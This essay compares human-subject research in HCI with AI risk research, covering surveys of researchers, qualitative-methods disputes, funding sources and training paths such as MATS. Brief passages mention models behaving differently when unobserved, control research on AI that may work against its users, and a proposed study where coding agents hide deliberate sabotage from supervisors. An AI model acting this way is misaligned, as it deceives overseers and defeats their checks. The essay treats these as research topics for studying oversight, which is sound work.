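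Researchers cannot reproduce some harms in an experiment. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts dealt with worst-case misuse. Real attackers do not volunteer for such studies, so students or professionals have to stand in for them, with different motives and less to lose. An ethics committee also would not let researchers erode doctors' skills for ten years to measure the effect on patient deaths. Researchers have to rely on partial substitutes, such as short trials, older cases of automation and theory.

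Chen and colleagues also describe two objections to their own emphasis on people. The first is that static tests of models are easier to scale and repeat. The second is that alignment researchers may do better to concentrate on systems that act for long periods without a user. The second objection is sound for some subjects. For example, researchers have to test a model to find out whether it behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. But questions about persuasion, dependence and human oversight are partly about people, so testing a model alone can answer them only in part.

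AI risk researchers who want human trials have few shared standards to follow. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the leading organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. A RAND paper uses the word for any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help given to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. Two studies that report "no uplift" may therefore have tested different things.

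AI risk researchers are interested in human trials, but often to learn about the AI rather than the people using it. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* calls for cheap experiments in which people work with AI, because good data are lacking. The experiments are meant to measure capabilities and help forecast AI progress, and their main outcome is how long a task takes. A team could finish tasks much faster while its members' judgement got worse.

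### What researchers value and what they practise

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, and interviewed 17, about how they regard human research. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of the survey respondents, 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative, which covers philosophy and ethical theory. The sociotechnical group is broader than HCI, since it also includes psychologists, social scientists and people who study fairness. The technical group is broader than AI risk research, too.

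The survey described four risks: the erosion of programming skills, the loss of minority languages, biased decisions by AI tools, and human extinction. Respondents rated how useful several methods would be for each risk. For skill erosion, the methods included repeated programming tests of a company's employees and an automated benchmark of whether an assistant empowers its users. Bo and colleagues compared the ratings of methods that involve people with those of methods that do not.

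Sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points higher on a five-point scale. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers (β = −0.32, p = 0.017). Governance researchers fell in between and did not differ significantly from the sociotechnical group.

The kind of risk mattered about as much as the researcher's discipline. The preference for human methods was 0.38 points smaller for low-risk problems and 0.33 points smaller for future ones. If the 0.74 refers to a serious, current problem, as these results imply, technical researchers still favoured human methods for such problems by 0.42 points. Skill erosion, the risk closest to weakened judgement, was classed in the survey as current but low-risk. For it, the model implies a preference of 0.36 points among sociotechnical researchers and an almost neutral 0.04 among technical ones. A different list of methods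 might have produced different figures.

Technical researchers also reported collaborating across disciplines less than the sociotechnical and governance groups did. Yet every group valued human research more than it practised it, whether quantitative or qualitative, in the laboratory or in the field. The survey asked how relevant or useful each method would be if respondents used it. They could express interest without giving anything up, and most researchers can think of more useful work than they have time to do.

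Bo and colleagues suspect that the true difference between disciplines is larger, because researchers who distrust human methods were less likely to take part. This bias seems especially likely in the interviews, since people had to volunteer for them after completing the survey.

### Time, money and careers

Respondents also rated how severely various barriers had affected their own ability to do human research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

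| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Ethics compliance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Impact on publication | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Impact on career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Time and money were the largest barriers to human research, but they did not differ significantly between disciplines, so they do not readily explain why technical researchers do less of it than sociotechnical researchers. Unfamiliarity fits the difference better, because sociotechnical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 0.87 and ethics compliance at 0.67, well below the technical group's ratings. Unfamiliarity could also result from doing little human research, so it may sustain the difference without having started it.

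The low ratings for publication and career count against the simple incentive explanation that researchers want to study people but fear the work will not get them published or hired. If that fear were the main obstacle, technical researchers should have rated it highly, but they rated it slightly below the average.

The sample limits this inference. About 71% of respondents worked or studied at universities, and only seven people worked in industry. A conference open to several disciplines attracts people who have already found an audience for interdisciplinary work and misses those who left because they could not make a career in the field. The question also concerned obstacles to respondents' own human research, so anyone who had never considered doing any would have had little to report.

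Career pressure may also leave researchers short of time. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work gives a good result. If employers count papers, a slow method puts researchers at a disadvantage even when nobody objects to it. Given the ratings, open hostility from journals and employers is unlikely to be the main barrier for these respondents, but pressure to publish quickly can't be ruled out.

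Some interviewees had faced open resistance. One had mentors who opposed working with human subjects. A doctoral student whose adviser was interested in benchmarks and artificial general intelligence planned to fit sociotechnical questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Another student, in a highly theoretical group, said empirical methods had little prestige there. She feared that if she studied people, colleagues would assume she did so because she was a woman. An average of 0.93 is compatible with a few cases as serious as these, but 17 volunteers are not enough to estimate how common they are.

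The cost figures also come from individual researchers and are not averages. One lost a major grant and so could not carry out a neuroscience-based study of human–AI interaction, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another put computational work at under $1,000 per paper. Neuroscience is an expensive way to study users, and the lower figure is hard to believe if it includes salaries. Liu and colleagues paid participants $2.60 each in their first trial and $3.40 in their second, or about $3,200 for 1,021 people, before any platform fees or staff costs. A short online experiment can therefore cost much less than the neuroscience study. A study of whether an assistant weakens doctors' judgement over several years would cost far more than a short experiment, because it would need specialists' time and hospitals' cooperation.

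### HCI's dispute over qualitative methods

Some researchers who accept experiments on people still distrust qualitative evidence, such as interviews and fieldwork. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that such evidence was perhaps easier to manipulate than numbers. HCI researchers have argued over similar doubts for decades.

HCI took its early standards from engineering and experimental psychology. Many researchers later turned to how people make sense of technology in a particular setting, and the early standards suit that work badly. In 2007 Harrison, Tatar and Sengers, in *The Three Paradigms of HCI*, treated this work as a third tradition alongside human factors engineering and cognitive science, and asked how HCI should decide what counts as legitimate research. They argued that criteria then at the margins of CHI should become central. *Double Binds and Double Blinds*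 describes how some critical HCI researchers, who use design to question the assumptions behind technology, adopted parts of the field's usual evaluation methods to win acceptance. The paper traces difficulties in three of its authors' projects to this tactic.

CHI and CSCW both publish qualitative research, so its place in HCI is largely settled. But *H is for human and how (not) to evaluate qualitative research* (Crabtree, 2025) found that the field still hasn't settled how reviewers judge it in practice. A leading HCI journal rejected a study of how practitioners deal with AI risk after a reviewer objected that it rested on two one-hour discussions with five people. Other qualitative researchers have complained that reviewers ask for proof that a few interviewees represent a wider population, or for scores showing how often two analysts gave the same passage the same label.

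Crabtree attributes such requests to positivism, the view that researchers should study people much as natural scientists study nature, by measuring them and looking for general causes. Interpretivists try to understand what actions mean to the people who take them. A positivist would say that five nurses are too few to show whether assistants weaken judgement. An interpretivist could reply that observing those nurses can show what checking an assistant's advice involves on a real ward, which a questionnaire sent to five thousand might miss. Their disagreement is easier to resolve once the claim is clear, because a claim that most nurses have stopped checking needs a large sample, while a description of how checking fails may not.

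When Crabtree submitted this argument to the same journal, an associate editor replied that HCI suffers from shallow interview studies with too little data. Both complaints may be correct. The evidence of unfair reviewing comes from Crabtree's own experience and from researchers who responded to a social media appeal, so it cannot show how often the problem occurs. Crabtree proposes replacing counts and scores with five criteria, including whether researchers examine their own part in producing the findings and whether a study offers ideas that help others see what to look for elsewhere.

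### Human-washing

Bo and colleagues see HCI's history as a guide for AI safety and ethics, because deliberate advocacy helped qualitative methods gain acceptance in HCI. They also warn against "human-washing", their term for superficially including human participants to make a study appear valid. If conferences began to expect human research before authors and reviewers knew how to judge it, researchers might include it only to meet that expectation. A developer could let twenty students talk to an assistant for five minutes, ask whether they still trusted their own judgement, and announce that user tests had found no harm.

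Several interviewees doubted the quality of existing studies. One called trials of human–AI interaction badly designed and poorly controlled, and another questioned how researchers measure trust in AI. Bo and colleagues add that uplift researchers worry about unrealistic tasks but rarely draw on the HCI and social science research that has dealt with them. They want technical researchers to understand the methods of neighbouring fields, but do not ask all of them to run human studies. A technical researcher with that knowledge would see that the developer's five-minute test measured the students' confidence but not their judgement.

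## Who pays for the research

University researchers in human-computer interaction depend largely on public grants, and secondarily on technology companies. AI risk researchers depend mostly on a few philanthropic funders. Those funders' giving has grown several times over since 2024, while the White House has tried to cut American public science funding by more than half. The difference between the fields is one of proportion, because companies fund research in both and some programmes combine public, philanthropic and company money.

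### Three ways of choosing projects

A public agency publishes a call that sets out the subject, the maximum budget and who may apply. Researchers submit proposals, which a panel of reviewers often compares in batches. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a programme officer then recommends which proposals to fund. NSF aims to answer most applicants within six months. This method suits researchers who can write a detailed plan, and it gives a chance to people the agency doesn't know. Winners must report on their progress and follow federal rules, such as NSF's requirement for training in research security.

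Companies fund research through competitions, gifts to professors, doctoral fellowships and conference sponsorship, or by hiring the researcher. Company staff decide what to fund, and they have reason to prefer work that could help the company's products or reputation. Gilbert (2025), in *Capital and CHI*, quotes Meta's description of its funding competitions as being for research "aligned with our mission". A gift may carry no written conditions, though a professor who hopes for another will want to stay on good terms with the donor. Conditions are more explicit when a researcher needs a company's data or staff. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, note that HCI researchers commonly sign non-disclosure agreements to study a firm from the inside, which limits what they can report.

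Philanthropic funders often look for grantees themselves. Their staff specialise in a subject, talk to researchers and sometimes suggest that they ask for more money. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It took 12 days from its first conversation with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman, to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and few applicants are so easy to assess. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide compiled by a smaller funder, lists a three-month limit for decisions on two of Coefficient's open calls.

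Panels and single grantmakers tend to make different mistakes. Panels can miss unusual ideas, because a proposal that half the panel loves and half distrusts will probably lose to one that everybody likes. A single grantmaker can fund such an idea almost alone. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project run by some students, which grew into MATS, now a large training programme for AI safety researchers (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). But no outside reviewer is there to point out subjects a grantmaker overlooks, and researchers outside the grantmaker's network may never be considered. HCI researchers run this risk more than most, since they share few venues with Coefficient's usual grantees.

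Coefficient and NSF have each adopted some of the other's methods for choosing grants. Coefficient issued a detailed open call for technical AI safety research in 2025 and made many of that year's grants through it. In a letter to computing researchers in early 2026, NSF (2026) announced that programme officers now have more discretion over how many reviews they obtain before deciding. NSF presents this as a way to save time, but it also gives individual officers more influence.

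### Public money for HCI

NSF's Human-Centered Computing programme pays for research on interfaces, accessibility, online collaboration and the social effects of computing. Its scope includes interaction with AI and the "benefits, effects, and risks of computing systems", so a study of how people supervise AI agents would fit. If a project only applies existing HCI techniques to another science, NSF sends the proposal to the programme for that science.

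NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025) is a joint call for eleven computing programmes, including human-centered computing. NSF expects to spend up to $280 million a year on 400 to 600 awards, if the money is available. An award can reach $1 million over four years, but a typical project receives $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years. The call sets no separate budget for human-centered computing. As a rough guide, an equal share would be about $25 million a year, but this is not an official figure.

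American universities, tribal nations and some nonprofit research organisations can apply. An AI safety nonprofit might qualify, but a company or an independent researcher would not. Nobody can take part in more than two proposals to these programmes within twelve months, which limits how often a rejected team can reapply.

Congress has so far protected most of NSF's budget. The White House asked for $3.90 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, less than 1% below the previous year. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) again proposes a cut, to $3.96 billion. The request would reduce funding for the computing directorate, which runs the human-centered computing programme, from $933 million in 2025 to $346 million. It would also close the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences and move some of its grants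 elsewhere.

NSF estimated that it would fund 18% of research proposals under its 2025 plan and 7% under its 2027 budget request. Both figures cover all the sciences, so the rates for HCI may differ. The request would cut AI spending by 32%, about half the percentage cut to the computing directorate's budget. Its description of that directorate lists AI, robotics, cybersecurity and quantum computing among the directorate's subjects, but not HCI. Under such a budget, HCI researchers would have a strong reason to present their work as AI research.

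In April 2026, a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) for fiscal year 2027, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations. The recommendation was an early step towards a budget. It would cut NSF's funding by 20%, a little over a third of the cut that the White House wanted.

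Neither a stable total nor peer review protects individual public grants from political risk. In April 2025 NSF began terminating awards it judged out of line with its priorities, including work on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion, and it ended more than a thousand within a few months. HCI researchers were exposed because misinformation and the needs of marginalised users are established subjects at CHI and CSCW. On the web page for its *FY 2027 Budget Request*, NSF still promises to eliminate "woke and weaponized grant programs". FABBS also noted the removal of the National Science Board, which approved the criteria NSF's reviewers use.

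In Europe, HCI researchers can apply to the European Research Council, which has about €16 billion for all subjects from 2021 to 2027. Its Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, are worth up to €1.5 million over five years. Panels judge the researcher and the idea on scientific excellence alone, in two stages that take most of a year. HCI comes under the computer science panel, so a proposal on interfaces competes with others on databases or cryptography. These grants suit a long research programme much better than a single experiment.

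### Company sponsorship and influence

Technology companies are the main sponsors of computer science conferences. Klaudia Jaźwińska reviewed the sponsors of 25 leading conferences from 2019 to 2021 in Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* Six of the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind. NSF was the only frequent sponsor that was not a company, and it usually gave $15,000 to $25,000. In 2021, CHI offered 34 benefits to companies that gave $50,000 or more.

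Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, objected in a comment that these facts do not show that companies control what anyone studies. He suggested that companies have hired so many professors that academics may be setting the companies' research agenda. He added that registration fees had covered the core costs of every conference he had worked on, so those conferences could survive without sponsors. Another commenter thought that sponsors mainly want to recruit students. These are good objections to the claim that companies control research, but sponsors could still influence it if researchers avoid questions that might offend a likely employer.

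The issue is more awkward at FAccT, because many of its papers examine its sponsors' products. Young and colleagues argue that companies use the conference to certify their commitment to ethics. Their main example is a paper FAccT accepted in 2021 about an audit of Pymetrics' software, which scores job applicants. Pymetrics paid a team at Northeastern University to do the audit within limits the company set. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The team tested the software against the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, if the software passes half of the men, it must pass at least 40% of the women. The software met the standard, and Pymetrics advertised it as "independently audited".

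Young and colleagues doubt that the audit team would have submitted an unfavourable result, and they object that the audit accepted the company's definition of fairness. They do not show that the result was wrong, and they acknowledge that the authors disclosed their funding and that a different arrangement might have led to the same conclusion. Reviewers probably knew little about the funding arrangement, since the submission was anonymous and FAccT did not yet require full funding disclosures at the review stage. The lead author was also on FAccT's executive committee at the time.

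One case cannot show how often company money affects what FAccT publishes. Young and colleagues cite evidence from medicine, where reviews of many clinical trials have found that company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. FAccT has too few comparable studies for such a test. Young and colleagues propose a public registry of research funding, far more places for activists and advocates, and a conference that encourages open conflict between its members' views. Even readers who reject the rest of the argument could use the registry to count how many studies companies fund.

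In FAccT's review of its own finances, *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) found that sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022, or 46% of the conference's costs. Companies supplied 71% of the sponsorship, which covered about a third of the costs. DeepMind, Sony AI and Amazon gave the most, at $75,000 each.

Dietterich's observation about registration fees does not hold for FAccT. Fees brought in $187,000 in 2022, while the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM's charge came to $336,500. (Barocas and Hildebrandt give the total as $386,500, which is $50,000 more than the items they list add up to.) A one-off ACM grant of $223,000 would have covered the shortfall that year, but without sponsors FAccT would have had to cut most of the $190,000 it spent on travel support and accessibility, which helps the people Young and colleagues want to bring in.

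Barocas and Hildebrandt give arguments for and against corporate sponsorship of FAccT. Sponsorship may distort the research agenda, lend sponsors legitimacy or make the conference too dependent to refuse their demands. It also keeps fees down and works as a kind of tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. Relying on foundations instead would raise similar concerns, in their view, because many foundations get their money from fortunes made in the technology industry and invest in the same companies. An academic conference that relied on foundations would also compete for money with civil society groups that have fewer other sources of funding.

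FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now puts all contributions into one fund and gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers or committees. Packages cost between $10,000 and $75,000, and the largest includes eight free registrations and a list of attendees who have agreed to share their details. Steering committee members can object to a proposed sponsor, and two objections force a vote. At the time of the 2023 review, every new sponsor faced a vote. The committee rejected Google and Meta in 2022. When the review appeared, 18 of the 72 committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences.

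These rules limit what a sponsor can buy from the conference. They do not cover research that companies pay for, so they would not have affected the Pymetrics paper. FAccT deals with such research separately, through funding disclosures, which it made more detailed in 2022. Barocas and Hildebrandt could not find a sponsorship policy at CHI or CSCW.

Gilbert makes a broader argument about CHI. He coins the term "technological capture" for the way investors' interests rule out technologies that would not bring them large returns. CHI has absorbed those interests, he argues, through founders who worked in industry, professors who move between universities and companies, and research on products that companies already own. He sorts CHI's research into four forms:

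- market-creating research, such as new devices that could become products;
- market-expanding research, which makes products easier to use or adapts them to other countries;
- market-aligned research, which serves profitable sectors such as health;
- externality-reducing research, which cleans up harms such as misinformation, perhaps so cheaply that companies escape regulation.

Gilbert's evidence is his reading of how the subcommittees for CHI 2025 described what they wanted. It shows that CHI's values resemble investors' interests, but the resemblance may have other explanations. Health, for example, is a profitable market and also matters to patients and public funders. Gilbert also reports that a search for CHI research mentioning Facebook found 2,760 results, compared with 795 for Wikipedia, although Wikipedia is much more open to researchers. Some of those papers may mention Facebook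 only because the researchers recruited participants there.

Gilbert accepts that some values, such as rigour, did not come from industry, and that CHI publishes work critical of capitalism, though he thinks such work is a small share of the total. A stronger test would compare researchers before and after they received company money, or compare funded researchers with similar applicants who were turned down. Until someone does this, Gilbert's argument is most useful for explaining why HCI researchers study so many existing products.

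### Philanthropic money for AI risk research

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August. Fieldbuilding means training people, running events and starting organisations, so these totals cover more than research. Its giving for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

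In 2025 Coefficient therefore committed more to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding than NSF planned to spend in a year on the eleven programmes in its joint call. The comparison somewhat overstates Coefficient's lead, because universities already pay the salaries of most professors who win NSF grants, while many of Coefficient's grantees have no other employer. The difference in growth is harder to discount. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to almost triple, an increase NSF could not make without Congress.

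Much of the new money goes to large organisations. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It has also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its giving, and large grants take less staff time per dollar. None of the projects it highlights is mainly about how people use AI, although these projects are not a representative sample of its grants.

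Manifund has estimated how much the other funders give. The figures below are partly guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds projects |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly its own research, with some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Its own research and occasional calls |
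| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Fast grants for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Periodic calls |

Manifund's figure for Coefficient, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because Manifund added up two Coefficient funds that also pay for other work. Including four smaller funders, the expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, with more than half coming from Coefficient.

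The field's funding is less diverse than the list makes it look. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give Coefficient most of its money. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Both men also support Lightcone Commons. A researcher whom Coefficient rejects can get a second opinion from SFF, but part of the money would come from the same donor.

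SFF and Lightcone Commons work more like a public agency than Coefficient does, because they take applications and ask several people to assess them. SFF had twelve part-time recommenders in 2026. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and several other well-known writers on LessWrong. So members of the AI risk community judge one another's proposals, much as HCI researchers do on NSF panels. If an HCI researcher applied to Lightcone Commons, the evaluators would know the forums well but might know little of the research published at CHI.

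SFF closed its main round on April 22, 2026 and published its recommendations more than five months later, on September 30. Its chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays. Days after the announcement, SFF withdrew one recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. This was a single grant, far fewer than NSF terminated, but it shows that private funders can also withdraw support for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

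### Programmes that combine the sources

NSF has run programmes with private funders on both sides of the divide. In 2019 it started a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, and each partner planned to contribute up to $10 million. Gilbert treats Amazon's role as an example of industry steering research, though NSF chose the projects. In 2023 NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme, with Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) and its main donors' foundation, Good Ventures. This programme distributed philanthropic money for AI safety to university researchers through ordinary peer review.

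NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program did little for HCI. NSF wanted machine learning systems that researchers could show to be safe with high confidence, and it expected applicants to support their safety claims with mathematical proof or with analysis backed by experiments. The program did not rule out research with people, but a study of whether supervisors notice a system's mistakes would have fit awkwardly. The first awards, worth $10.9 million, went mainly to technical projects such as safe reinforcement learning. A public agency and its reviewers supported much the same kind of work as a private funder might have chosen, because NSF and its partners had defined safety as a property of the machine.

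The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is more open to research on people. Its research agenda includes cognitive science, particularly the errors people make when they oversee AI, alongside subjects such as complexity theory and interpretability. A psychologist could therefore apply with a project in their own field. The fund offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Manifund names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among its backers.

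Company money also reaches AI risk research in other ways. The nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in funding commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Companies are also prominent at the machine learning conferences where AI risk researchers publish. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which the share of NeurIPS and ICML papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. It also found that seven of the twelve members of NeurIPS's board in 2025 had company affiliations.

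The worry about FAccT therefore also applies to AI risk research. A nonprofit that tests a developer's models with money from an association of developers has a conflict of interest similar to that of the Pymetrics auditors, though pooling money from several companies reduces any one company's influence. Some philanthropic funders take precautions. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI safety companies but by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

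Such precautions will become harder as more of the world's philanthropic fortunes come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its ability to pay for safety research depends partly on the company's success. Coefficient expects the AI boom to bring many new donors. Barocas and Hildebrandt's point that foundations' money often comes from the industry under study could soon apply more to AI risk research than to FAccT.

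### Where a $300,000 study could apply

Suppose an HCI professor at an American university wants to know how well 120 programmers catch serious mistakes by AI agents, and whether the programmers get worse at this over several months. The study would cost $300,000 over two years, as much as the human–AI interaction study that one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees could not afford.

NSF's Human-Centered Computing programme is the obvious first choice. Its next target date is February 4, 2027. The professor's budget of $150,000 a year is at the lower end of the typical range, and her project is shorter than most. Reviewers would want the study to explain something general about supervision, such as why attention fades, and not just rate one product. If NSF met its six-month target, she would hear in August 2027. Newer agents would probably be out by then, so she should leave the choice of agent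 open. Her chance of success would be about 18% at the agency-wide rate for 2025 and 7% under the 2027 budget request. With a grant, she could publish whatever she found.

A company that sells coding agents could give researchers records of how its customers supervise those agents, which NSF cannot. Its staff would ask whether the results could improve the product. They would also have reason to fear press coverage of customers missing dangerous errors, and might ask to see the paper before publication. A researcher could protect herself by accepting data but no money, and by getting a written agreement that she can publish. Conference sponsorship would not help her, because it pays for events rather than studies.

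Coefficient would be harder to approach. The open calls that Manifund listed in November 2026 were for training, events and similar work. Coefficient was also offering $200,000 or more to people founding new AI safety organisations, but a single university study would not qualify. The professor would have to interest a grantmaker directly and explain how the study reduced the risk of a catastrophe. If the study covered only ordinary programming errors, the grantmaker might see it as a matter of product quality. The case would be stronger if some of the agents tried to hide deliberate sabotage, because the study would then test whether people can supervise an AI system that works against them.

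SFF's Speculation Grants are a faster route. About 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away between main rounds. This study would use 60% to 75% of one person's budget, so the professor would need an unusually enthusiastic supporter. A smaller request for a pilot study would be more likely to succeed. A Speculation Grant would also make her eligible for SFF's next main round.

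The Alignment Project looks like the best match in subject and size whenever it has an open round. Its reviewers would probably ask what the results imply for methods of overseeing AI, so they would likely also welcome the sabotage condition.

The professor could submit the same basic experiment to NSF and to an AI safety funder, as long as she told each about the other. But if she splits the 120 programmers evenly between agents that make honest mistakes and agents that hide sabotage, only 60 remain to answer her original question, and the margin of error on that answer grows by about 40%. To keep the original precision, she would need another 120 people, which could take the budget well beyond $300,000.

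## Training, hiring and promotion

A professor can wait six months for a grant decision because her university pays her in the meantime. Junior researchers have less time to spare and tend to spend it on whatever will get them their next post, which in HCI is mostly archival papers and in AI risk research is more often the good opinion of someone already in the field.

### From an HCI doctorate to tenure

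An HCI career usually begins with a five- or six-year doctorate in a computing or information department. Professors decide whom to admit, based mainly on research experience, grades and letters of recommendation. Doctoral applications to a group of departments that CRA tracks rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025. These figures cover all of computing, so applications in HCI may have grown faster or slower.

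After students are admitted, anonymous reviewers at CHI and CSCW do much of the judging of their work. A student who gets one project a year through review would finish with about five archival papers. Departments also count papers. The University of Maryland College of Information's *CHI 2026 Roundup* (2026) celebrates 19 papers from the university's HCI laboratory and mentions its four workshops and one poster separately. Many students also spend a summer or two as interns at a company, and a researcher who has seen them work there can later recommend or hire them.

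*Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients*, from NSF's statistics office (NCSES), describes what people with new American computing doctorates planned to do next in 2024. Of the 2,256 who reported their plans, 56.5% had a definite job, 19.6% had a postdoctoral position and 22% were still looking. About 36% of the whole group were going to companies, 10% to tenure-track faculty posts and less than 2% to nonprofits, so few doctoral students in computing will see a classmate leave for an AI safety nonprofit.

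A faculty search committee reads candidates' papers, letters and research plans, then invites a few people to give a talk. Some recruiting happens at conferences. At CHI 2026, the HCI department of an AI university in Abu Dhabi advertised posts at every rank. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016), which used the publication records of 2,528 computer science faculty, notes that the value of a venue varies by subfield. A committee without an HCI member might undervalue a CSCW paper, and would probably find a post on the Alignment Forum even harder to judge.

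*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024), a study of US-based computer science professors of Chinese descent, found that the time between doctorate and first faculty post had grown over two decades in all four fields it covered. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* recorded a 6.6% fall in the number of assistant professors, although departments expected to hire about 11.5% more of them the following year.

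An American assistant professor usually comes up for tenure in the sixth year. Departmental colleagues, a university committee and outside professors who write confidential letters assess her papers, citations, grants and teaching. Someone who starts a doctorate at 23 could easily be 35 before the final decision. Company research jobs involve less waiting, since teams can hire straight from the doctorate, but a team can also close or change direction when the company does.

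### From a reading group to an AI safety job

A career in AI risk can begin without an application, when someone joins a reading group or starts posting on LessWrong, like the imaginary student Ahmed and colleagues describe. Only readers judge their work at this stage, which may last months or years.

The next step is often a short fellowship. MATS, which stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, has released unusually detailed data on its admissions. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 126 of them, or 5.7%, received offers. Transformer reports that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Entry can take several attempts: about 26% of the summer applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

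Language models did the early sorting. They screened out applicants below a minimum standard and scored the rest, and 804 people got as far as the mentors, who shortlisted 189. On the empirical track, by far the largest, the score was:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution meant machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. MATS multiplied an applicant's research skills score by 1 if their experience directly matched the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.

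This adjustment could easily decide an HCI researcher's application. Suppose an HCI student scores 9 out of 10 for research skills, 5 for technical execution and 9 for soft skills, while a machine learning student with directly relevant experience scores 7, 8 and 6. Without the adjustment, the HCI student would have the higher total, 7.6 to 7.2. If her experience counted as adjacent, her total would fall to 6.9, and if it counted as distant, to 5.8. A mentor who studies the inside of neural networks has good reason to want relevant experience, but under this formula skill at studying people counts for less unless the mentor studies people too. The HCI student might do better on the policy tracks, where MATS scored analytical communication instead of technical execution, according to its *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*

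MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not. The gap was much smaller for referees in social science, the humanities or policy (10.3% with, 8.4% without). MATS had no separate category for HCI professors. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between applicants, and people with a referee in AI safety have usually done some work in the field, so the reference itself may explain only part of the gap.

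The MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and over 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", according to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* Applications for the winter 2027 cohort closed on September 6, 2026, and the programme starts on January 19. A successful applicant with a full extension would be looking for a permanent job about nineteen months after applying, when a doctoral student who started at the same time would be in the second year.

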